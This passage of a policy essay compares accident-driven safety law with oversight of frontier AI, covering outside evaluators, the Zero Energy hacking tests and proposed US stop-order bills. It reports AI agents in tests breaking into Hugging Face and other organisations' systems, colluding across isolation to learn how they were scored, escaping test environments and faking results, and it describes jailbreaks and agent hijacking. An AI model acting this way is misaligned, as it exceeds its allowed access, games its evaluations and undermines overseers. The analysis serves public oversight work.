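Both ratios leave out the benefit of preventing another disaster. By the paper's count, 68 of the 295 deaths in underground coal mines during the period occurred in the five disasters, at mines the study excluded. If greater caution reduced disaster deaths as much as other deaths, the safety gains would rise to about $2.44 an hour. The lost output would still cost about twice that, so the extra caution looks expensive unless a life is worth far more than $6.5 million.

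That does not show that inspections or stop orders cost too much. MSHA did not inspect the neighbouring mines more often after a disaster, so something else, perhaps fear of blame, changed their behaviour. States gained an average of 280 coal-mining managers in the second year, which suggests that companies paid for more supervision. Penalties aimed at the worst mines may improve safety more cheaply than widespread fear after a disaster, since Li's ratio is lower, at 1.3, but the two studies used different methods.

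After a single miner died, inspections at that mine rose by 31% in the following year. Less severe accidents fell by 14% in the second year, but there was no significant effect on severe accidents or output. A disaster at another operator's mine therefore seems to have influenced operators more than extra inspections after a death at their own. However, the reduction in accidents was no longer significant more than two years after a disaster, although output may have stayed lower.

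### Whether accidents make good laws

Defenders of passing laws after accidents can argue that no other approach works. Before an accident, operators know what a new rule would cost them, but the people it would save do not know that it would save them. After an accident, the victims and their families are known, and legislators who opposed a rule may have to defend their position in public. The Senate committee's arguments in 1840 were sound, but Congress did not act on them for 12 years.

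Critics reply that legislators in a hurry write bad rules. The 1838 law made crews open the safety valve whenever a steamboat stopped. The Senate committee warned that this could cause explosions, because steam escaped while the pumps were idle, which lowered the water level in the boiler. Legislators may also focus on the most recent accident, as Congress did in 2006. But the most shocking accidents sometimes do the most harm. On the western rivers in 1839, explosions caused four of 41 steamboat accidents but 39 of the 46 deaths.

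A law's quality seems to depend less on the accident than on the work that preceded the law. In 1889 Parliament could act quickly and sensibly because inspectors had spent decades working out what railways needed. After Piper Alpha, the government took almost three years to move offshore safety out of the energy ministry, but Lord Cullen's inquiry kept attention on the subject and produced a detailed plan. Upper Big Branch shows the risk of waiting for an inquiry when nobody has promised to act on its findings. Advisory inspectors can therefore be valuable even when operators ignore them, because their reports give legislators something to enact when an accident makes them willing to act.

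### Rules made before a disaster

Governments sometimes act before an accident. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required a licence for private nuclear reactors and let the Atomic Energy Commission suspend or revoke it. The first full-scale American nuclear power station started in 1957, and the Three Mile Island accident happened in 1979. Congress also separated the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion in 1974 without waiting for a major reactor accident, whereas Japan did so only after Fukushima.

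In 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues to pause some genetic engineering experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because nobody knew whether the results could spread disease. Two years later the US National Institutes of Health issued safety guidelines. Institutions it funded had to comply or risk losing their grants, but companies using their own money did not have to comply.

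Both cases show that legislators and funders can act on a danger that experts have only predicted. They don't prove that early rules prevent disasters, since the technology might have been safe enough without them. Acting early was probably easier because the atomic bomb had already shown what nuclear energy could do, and because neither technology yet had a large private industry with much to lose from regulation.

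## What outside evaluators of frontier AI can do today

AI is already a large private industry, and outsiders mostly inspect it by invitation. Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Evaluators test these models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and look for ways around the safeguards against misuse. They also test whether a model ignores the limits its users set. Of the five main evaluators described below, only the European Commission's AI Office has binding power.

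| Evaluator | Who grants access | Who pays | Who may publish | Recent testing time | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, a non-profit | The developer | Donors, though developers supply free use of their models | METR, after the developer's redactions | Six days at OpenAI | METR can report it |
| Apollo Research, a company | The developer | Partly customers | Depends on the contract | About three days for one model | Apollo can advise the developer |
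| AI Security Institute (AISI), UK | The developer | UK government | AISI | Four days for one model | AISI can warn the developer and the public |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), US | The developer | US government | CAISI and the developer | Repeated tests of OpenAI's models | CAISI can report it to the developer |
| AI Office, EU | EU law | EU budget | The Commission, except for trade secrets | No fixed limit | The Commission can require changes, restrict sales or impose a fine |

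Evaluators do not need permission to test open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. The strongest models are not open-weight.

### Private evaluators

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An agent is a model that takes actions on a computer by itself. OpenAI then invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI first planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice, partly to fill gaps they had found in the data. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning.

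OpenAI also decided what the researchers would investigate, excluding earlier incidents during training, its own inquiry and its plans to prevent a repeat. It could redact anything that was not already public, and it allowed METR to publish only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report contained more than 100. In return, METR could describe these terms and tell readers whether any important redaction remained unexplained, a useful safeguard against OpenAI quietly removing an important finding. METR reported that none did.

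METR took no payment for this work, though it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. It also refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, according to its funding page. But it still depends on developers for access, so they keep control over who evaluates them. The earlier experiments on auditors suggested that this kind of control distorts findings more than payment does. METR acknowledged that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents influenced its judgments while it drafted the report and negotiated redactions, but it stands by its conclusions.

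Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive people, announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and cited growing demand for its evaluations (Apollo Research, 2026). It is also setting up a team to build safety products, starting with software that monitors agents. If developers buy these products, Apollo will have the same kind of conflict of interest as the Gujarat auditors who sold consulting to the plants they audited. It has adopted governance rules intended to protect its mission.

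Apollo Research had only about three days to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to MindStudio, a software company. More time with finished models would not solve the whole problem. In September Apollo argued that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The main model involved was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, so a check before release would have missed it. Apollo therefore wants evaluators embedded in the companies with the same access as employees, similar to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. These evaluators would need an invitation from the company, however, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can send resident inspectors to a plant without the owner's consent.

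### Government institutes

The UK's AISI is publicly funded, so it doesn't have to please developers for income, but it too relies on them for early access. It has nevertheless published unwelcome results. On 28 September 2026, AISI reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on the software supply chain more often than earlier OpenAI models did. When OpenAI released the model on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) described Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, meaning more likely to act as its developers intend. The two organisations used different tests, so both findings may be correct, but buyers had only OpenAI's description for the first 25 days.

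An earlier case shows AISI's limits more clearly. In April it needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a technique for getting around the model's safeguards. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said that its own tests confirmed the improvement. AISI could not properly test the final version, but OpenAI released the model anyway (Transformer, *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*, 2026). The new safeguards may have been good, but the developer decided that the danger was gone, a decision that American mining law leaves to the inspector.

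CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, belongs to the Commerce Department. Transformer cites a report that the department had begun bringing in Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as the centre's director but then changed its mind. It reportedly chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's science office. Whatever the reason, the centre has little protection from the politicians above it.

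### The Zero Energy tests

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of Zero Energy, its hardest test of hacking ability so far. AISI spent five months building a simulated company network for the test, without deliberately planting a way in. Each model had to obtain an administrator's credential without hints. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. If its true success rate on this network were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. Its median run cost $168.

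The models achieved this result in favourable conditions. AISI had turned off OpenAI's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error let the models start closer to the target than AISI intended. The result therefore does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a well-defended company.

No decision by OpenAI appears to have depended on AISI's tests. OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its own highest risk rating for hacking, Critical, and released it almost three months before AISI published its results. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before its release, so OpenAI could have taken those results into account. OpenAI also rates that model Critical and did not comment on the findings. There is no public sign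 that the results delayed the release or changed its terms.

AISI could not restrict the models, but publishing its test results was useful because they affected official advice to potential victims. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to treat risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix flaws in systems exposed to the internet within hours. It expects open-weight models to have similar abilities during 2027.

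The tests also suggest why short visits are a problem. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, so an evaluator with three days could start many runs at once but would have little time to study the results and try again.

### Tests that reached real systems

The Hugging Face attack was one of several cases in 2026 in which models entered real systems during tests. METR found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have been looking mainly for information about how a program would score their test.

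Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had entered the systems of three organisations. Irregular, which was testing Claude for Anthropic, had mistakenly left the model connected to the internet, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). During a routine test at AISI, agents also took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results.

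The incidents at Irregular and AISI happened during testing by outside evaluators. An AI evaluator has to run a model to find out what it does, and running it can create a hazard, which measuring methane in a mine normally does not. Any law that gives evaluators access to more dangerous models will therefore need to cover the evaluators' security. AISI said on 1 October that it had tightened its security and still had work to do.

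OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, led the investigation and chose the outsiders who would check parts of it, including the security company CrowdStrike. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not verify the report's claims. METR now wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and examine their training data.

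OpenAI also decided for itself when to stop work. In August it announced that it had paused some training for two weeks. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a new internal rule that monitoring software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the training run or test. The rule is stricter than an imminent danger order in one respect, because staff must stop the work even if they are only unsure. But OpenAI employs the staff and can change the rule.

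OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access. It described this pause in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. OpenAI itself decided to stop and to resume, and the public has to rely on its account of the incident and the repairs. Stopping work is expensive, so the pauses are still good evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously.

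Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's leadership can reject safeguards recommended even by its own safety advisers, a group of senior staff. OpenAI has been rewriting the framework since August. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause the training of models it could not control (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). In August it argued that its guardrails prevent the misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). The three intrusions by Claude are evidence against that claim, even though a contractor's mistake made them possible.

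### The developers' case for voluntary testing

Developers argue that voluntary testing already makes their products safer. The best example in OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) involves ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI found two flaws that it first thought attackers could not exploit. Its staff then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent and took control in about half of their attempts. An attacker could have impersonated the user on other websites. OpenAI says that early access and quick feedback led to repairs, and that such work raises standards across the industry.

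This is a good argument for cooperation, and it resembles the case for persuasion in *Responsive Regulation*. CAISI's engineers found something that OpenAI had missed, and they might have found less if the company had answered their questions through lawyers. METR's fear of discouraging invitations rests on similar reasoning. But OpenAI and CAISI wanted the same thing, since a security hole in ChatGPT Agent would hurt OpenAI's customers. Voluntary testing is harder to rely on when a finding would delay a profitable release, because the developer can proceed anyway, as with GPT-5.5.

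### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, with access to the source code if necessary. It can then require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for refusing it access to a model.

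The power to restrict sales is probably a stronger deterrent than the fine. Suppose a developer earns $20 billion a year, a quarter of it in the EU, and delaying a release for more safety work would cost it $300 million. If the chance of being caught and penalised is 25%, the maximum fine of $600 million amounts to an expected loss of $150 million, which is less than the cost of the delay. Six months without European sales would cost the developer $2.5 billion, an expected loss of $625 million, which is more than the cost of the delay.

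The Commission's first major test is still at an early stage. It asked Anthropic and OpenAI in October for information about the summer's incidents and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December, though it could wait until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. A mine inspector can order people out within minutes, but almost five months after the attack on Hugging Face there is still no formal case, and OpenAI has released both Astra models in the meantime.

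The companies may also dispute whether the Act applies. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. That reading would let the Commission act only after a containment failure, although its power is meant to prevent such failures. The Commission could instead argue that the companies failed to assess risks during development, as Article 55 of the Act seems to require. OpenAI's incident also happened about three weeks before the enforcement powers began, although the duties were already in force.

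The AI Office's staff do not depend on the developers for pay or access. The Commission both promotes and regulates AI in Europe, a combination that caused trouble at MMS and in Japan. But the companies now under scrutiny are American, so pressure for leniency is more likely to come from the US government. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms.

### State laws and proposed audits

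California, New York and Illinois all require large frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it (DLA Piper, 2026). Only Illinois requires an outside audit. California's law requires developers to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any.

Illinois's governor signed the state's AI safety law on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must have an independent third party audit their compliance each year. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, 2026). Even the higher penalty is at most 0.6%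 of such a developer's annual revenue, so it is unlikely to influence a major release.

Another weakness of the Illinois audit is that the developer hires the auditor, a problem that Gujarat's reform removed. The developer also writes much of the plan that it must follow, so an auditor could find perfect compliance with a poor plan. Japan's "homework style" nuclear regulation had a similar fault. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have the government license the private bodies that assess very large developers.

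*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes stronger safeguards for auditors' independence. Auditors would disclose their financial ties to developers and work under standard terms, so that companies could not shop for a favourable auditor. Staff would have to wait before moving between developers and auditors. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies, and for an independent body that could revoke bad auditors' accreditation. Its many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and other organisations that might do the audits, so some of them would benefit if the paper increased demand for audits. That is a reason to examine its case for more auditing carefully, but the independence rules would mostly restrict the auditors.

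The paper also defines four assurance levels, which tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company provides. The paper recommends it as the minimum for frontier AI.
- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and covers the whole company, including its security and how it makes safety decisions. The paper wants the leading developers to reach this level soon.
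- Levels 3 and 4 require auditors to take progressively less on trust. At level 4 they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either level.

The owner of the Upper Big Branch mine kept hazards out of its official books, and a level 1 audit would be poorly equipped to detect similar concealment by an AI developer.

An AI audit can also go out of date within days, because developers keep changing their models and safeguards. The paper's proposed remedy is for each finding to lapse automatically when its main assumptions stop being true. Under that rule, AISI's findings on GPT-5.5's safeguards would have lapsed when OpenAI changed those safeguards. Readers would have known that nobody outside the company had properly checked the final version, but OpenAI could still have released it.

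## Proposals to give governments or AI evaluators power to stop a model

No outside evaluator in the United States can stop an AI model, but the federal government has already done so. US export controls forced Anthropic to halt access to two of its models on 12 June 2026. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Anthropic restored access a day later. Export controls exist to keep technology out of foreign hands, so they are a poor tool for judging whether a model is safe for Americans to use. Several proposals in Congress would create a power to stop models on safety grounds, but they differ on who should hold it and how much proof its use should require.

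### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. Its heaviest duties would fall on "very large" developers, which have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, over three years, earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. Each would need an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security.

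Illinois will require audits that check whether a developer follows its own safety plan. An IVO would also judge whether the plan is good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill counts a risk as catastrophic if the model could contribute, in one of several listed ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The listed ways include helping someone build a biological weapon and escaping the developer's control. IVOs would see unredacted records and examine models that a company uses only internally. They would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months.

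An IVO could only recommend corrections. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would have another seven to give an opinion on it. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to reply, but none for rejecting the advice. An IVO would therefore be an advisory inspector, much like the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but with a stronger right to information.

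If an IVO determines that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Only the Secretary can then issue a stop order, and the Secretary may decline. The order could cover a model's development, release or internal use, and could apply to everyone or only to certain users.

The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgment. The developer normally gets a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary can skip that step in an emergency. The order takes effect on delivery and lasts at most 45 days. If the developer asks for a hearing within ten days, the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request and must show that adequate evidence supports the order. A final order, which needs a full written finding, lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a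 new finding.

The hearing is a weak safeguard because the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary picks, conducts it. A mine operator, by contrast, can appeal to a commission separate from the agency that closed the mine. Courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds.

Disobeying an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in about $55 million a day, so it might be able to afford a single daily fine. Its executives would probably worry more about the criminal penalty for wilful violations, up to ten years in prison.

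The meaning of "imminent" is also uncertain. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. Under a literal reading, the Secretary could act on a material risk that exists today even if the harm is months away. But such wording can be applied more narrowly, as it was in mining law when the review commission cancelled the Utah Power & Light order.

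### Who would choose the verifier

The developer would choose its IVO, because the bill requires it to "retain" one. It would presumably pay the IVO too, though the bill has no rule on IVO fees. For a separate yearly compliance audit, the bill forbids payment that depends on the result, but it leaves IVOs' conflicts of interest to regulations that the Under Secretary would write.

The bill includes a version of Gujarat's re-checks, since the Under Secretary could order another assessment to validate the first. An IVO would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the weakness and recommended a sufficient remedy. This would give IVOs a reason to be candid. But a developer could choose a lenient IVO, and the threat of decertification did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest while plants chose them.

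Under the immunity clause, an IVO that was unsure would have more to fear from making a referral than from keeping quiet, apart from the danger to its licence. After a catastrophe, victims could sue a licensed IVO only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. An IVO that raised a false alarm would have no similar protection against losing its client.

### The bill's prospects

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. On 19 November Trahan instead published a summary of a revised version, which would let states keep laws stricter than the federal one. Ten days later she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

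House Republicans want to pass AI legislation before the new Congress begins on 3 January, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Any bill not passed by then will have to start again. Democrats will control both chambers, which may help a stricter bill, but they will still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes him as hostile to anything that could slow the industry.

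### Rival proposals

Anthropic has been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October. Its threshold for harm resembles the FRONTIER Act's, but only a federal judge could stop a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the Commerce Department would have to petition the court and prove a foreseeable, imminent risk from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. Developers could pay their evaluators if the fee did not depend on the result.

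Those evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but would not need a licence. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, adds that they could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. The judge would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving a dangerous model available.

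Anthropic has reasons to want a judge involved. The Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February, four months before the export controls halted its models. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary with a grudge could take a company's best product off the market for six weeks before any court looked at the evidence. The draft guards against this by making the government wait, but that also protects a dangerous model. A better compromise would be to let the Secretary stop the model at once and have a court review the order within days.

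Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said after the leak that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would address some of the other criticisms, without committing to license evaluators or change the court procedure. Hashim also credits the draft with good rules on company security and on models that escape containment.

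Representative Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wants the government to review the most advanced models and has said private audits alone are not enough, according to Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. Government review would end the developer's power to choose its assessor and would concentrate the work in agencies that answer to the president.

By mid-October, Senate Majority Leader John Thune had drafted a bill on catastrophic AI risks with fellow Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. The top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee has published a separate framework, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

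The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to stop a model. Developers would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would face penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers only systems offered to outside customers and excludes incidents during structured tests. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill's introduction, began in such a test with an unreleased model. The FRONTIER Act avoids this gap because its stop orders can cover development and internal use.

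### A dangerous finding on day 0

Suppose that on day 0 an evaluator finds that a model already on sale can guide a beginner through making a biological weapon.

A mine inspector who found an equally urgent danger would order people out that day, and an appeal would not suspend the order.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO could wait until day 3 to refer the matter to the Secretary, who has no deadline for answering. If the Secretary issued a provisional order that day without notice, the developer could request a hearing until day 13 and would have a decision by day 43. The order would lapse on day 48 unless the Secretary had replaced it with a final one, which could last until day 138. If the Secretary first gave the developer time to fix the problem, the model would stay on sale during that time, which the bill does not limit.

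The 72-hour clock starts later in Anthropic's draft, at the end of the evaluator's assessment, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. If the assessment ended on day 0, the Commerce Department would hear by day 3. If it ran for three more weeks, the department might not hear until day 24. If the department then needed two weeks to prepare its case and the judge two weeks to decide it, the model would stop on day 31 or day 52, though a judge might act faster in an emergency.

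Under voluntary testing, the evaluator would report its findings to the developer, which could withdraw the model immediately or keep selling it. The accord that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies signed with Trump in September is also voluntary, so it would not change this.

| Rules | Who can order a halt | When it could start | Who must make the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Act | The inspector | Day 0 | The operator must appeal, and the order stands meanwhile |
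| FRONTIER Act | The Commerce Secretary | Day 3, if the IVO takes its full 72 hours and the Secretary acts at once | The Secretary, at a hearing after the halt |
| Anthropic draft | A federal judge | Day 31 or 52 in this example | The Commerce Department, before any halt |
| Voluntary testing | The developer | Any day, or never | The evaluator, who can only persuade |

Whether to stop a model before a dispute over an evaluator's finding is resolved depends on how often evaluators are right. Suppose that, if the finding is correct, the model has a one in 2,000 chance each day of causing a $10 billion disaster. Leaving it on sale would then cost an average of $5 million a day. If blocking the dangerous uses costs the developer and its customers $2 million a day, stopping first is worthwhile when the finding has more than a 40% chance of being correct. For a $100 billion disaster, the threshold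 is 4%. For a $1 billion disaster, the smallest the bill covers, stopping first would cost more than it saved even if the finding were certain to be correct.

The Secretary might not make that calculation impartially. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, a double role like the ones that compromised offshore oil inspection and Japanese nuclear regulation. The Secretary can also be fired by the president, who, AP reports, sees AI as driving the stock market. Even the regulators of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, who were more independent than a cabinet member, drafted a shutdown order and never issued it.

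### How AI differs from mines and factories

There is no agreed threshold at which a model is too dangerous, whereas methane has a known explosive range. Each applicant for an independent verification organisation (IVO) licence would propose its own benchmarks, so two IVOs could examine the same model and disagree. The trial in Norwegian home care suggested that inspectors' orders work better on hazards the inspectors can specify. A stop order only has to specify which feature to switch off or which customers to exclude, so an AI evaluator can write one even if it doesn't know how to make the model safe.

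Dangerous abilities are also harder to detect than coal dust. They may appear only when someone finds the right way to test for them, so a test that finds none is weaker evidence of safety than a mine tunnel free of dust. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that it is becoming harder to understand why models behave as they do. A stop order against a model will therefore usually rest on more disputable evidence than one against a mine, which makes the case for a quick, independent appeal stronger in AI.

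Legislation can fix the problem of access. An IVO's right to question staff and examine systems on request would give it access more like a resident nuclear inspector's than like that of an evaluator who gets three days with a finished model. But the bill does not provide for stationing anyone at the company, and an IVO could meet the minimum with two reports a year.

Two reports a year may be too few. OpenAI released a successor to GPT-6 Astra just over ten weeks after the original, so a model could be released and replaced between reports. The bill requires an extra report within seven days after an IVO determines that an earlier finding no longer holds, but the IVO has to notice the change first. The stop orders are better suited to rapid releases because, unless the Secretary decides otherwise, they also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

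Halting a model that runs on the developer's own computers is easier to reverse than most industrial shutdowns. Anthropic's models were back in use a day after the export restrictions ended. This ease of reversal favours giving someone the power to stop a model on incomplete evidence, provided the halt is short. But customers may lose a tool they rely on, and those who switch to a rival may not return.

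A stop order comes too late once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The order binds the developer and anyone who knowingly helps it, but it cannot remove copies from other people's computers. The FRONTIER Act would require a public report before or when the weights are released, but it would not require permission to release them. For open-weight models, the power to stop a model is useful only if someone assesses the model before release.

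Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes one sponsor as saying that the bill covers only a "handful of companies". Having so few developers makes close inspection affordable, but it also makes IVOs dependent on each client. Suppose six developers count as very large and pay equal fees. Even an IVO that assessed all six and had no other income would get about 17% of its revenue from each, above the 10% to 15% that auditors' independence rules typically allow. An IVO with two clients would get half from each. A fund that collected the fees and assigned the IVOs would suit this market better than a cap on the share of income an IVO can get from one client.

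There are also too few AI companies for researchers to repeat the experiments on auditors in Gujarat or compile time series like those from American coal mines. As with nuclear reactors, a decade without a catastrophe would be weak evidence that the law had worked.

Expertise may be the scarcest resource for both IVOs and government reviewers. An IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry, but many of the people who understand frontier models work or have worked for the companies that make them. Government reviewers would need the same people, and the mine safety agency had trouble hiring experienced inspectors even for a much older technology. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) predicts that Congress will ask how recent changes in leadership and staff at the Commerce Department's testing centre have affected its capacity and independence.

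### Supporters and critics

Fathom, a non-profit that developed the idea of licensed AI verifiers, supports the FRONTIER Act. Fathom (2026) argues that competing verifiers can improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite rules, and that the government can remove verifiers that do poor work. Fathom does not accept donations from corporations, including frontier AI developers, so it has no obvious financial stake in their choice of verifier. Competition may still reward leniency, because the verifiers' customers are the developers. Verifiers will compete on rigour only if the Under Secretary revokes licences.

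Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent. This would repair the FRONTIER Act's most important omission. The Mine Act sets deadlines for correction and backs them with withdrawal orders, but the FRONTIER Act has no real equivalent. It provides almost nothing between a recommendation, which a developer can reject, and an emergency suspension, which a Secretary will hesitate to order. The olive mill study found large gains from compulsory repairs, the step that is missing here.

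OpenAI's lobbyists are backing regulatory provisions in the bill, according to Amuse on X, which cites reporting by the Washington Examiner. The company's support suggests that the duties are workable, but OpenAI would also benefit from the bill, because the July text would replace several state laws with one federal standard and let the company choose its own IVO. Its support would be stronger evidence if it continued after an amendment removed that choice.

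Most safety advocates quoted on the Anthropic draft prefer the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said it was more than other frontier developers had offered, but weaker than the House bill. He expects unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks, roughly as happened in Gujarat. Calvin thinks the draft could make it harder for a court to restrict a model than it is now, because it would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending one on catastrophic-risk grounds.

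Other advocates found even the House approach too weak. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project complained that the draft circulated in June replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". Trahan's November revision largely addresses that objection by allowing stricter state laws to stand, but this gives industry groups that want one national rulebook less reason to support the bill.

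Jim Germer argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (2026) that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verifiers and records made at the time of each decision. The bill gives IVOs access to a company's records and requires both sides to keep assessment reports for five years. It does not clearly require developers to record safety decisions as they make them, so an IVO could find gaps like those in Upper Big Branch's official books.

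The opposite worry is that licensing will create a bottleneck. Amuse on X imagines a country where only three firms may inspect bridges and each appointment takes nine months, so the shortage works like a ban. Large companies could afford to wait, while a new rival might run out of money. The bill partly guards against this because small developers would not need an IVO, IVOs could subcontract specialised work, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether there were enough IVOs. A shortage also could not directly block a release, because developers would not need an IVO's approval to launch a model.

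The duty to hire an IVO starts a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for a client. If that IVO could serve only one developer and no others were available, the remaining developers would face fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire one. Congress could fix this by starting the one-year period only when there are enough IVOs for every developer that needs one. Dropping the licence requirement, as Anthropic's draft does, would also end the shortage, but it would let developers hire auditors whom nobody had checked.
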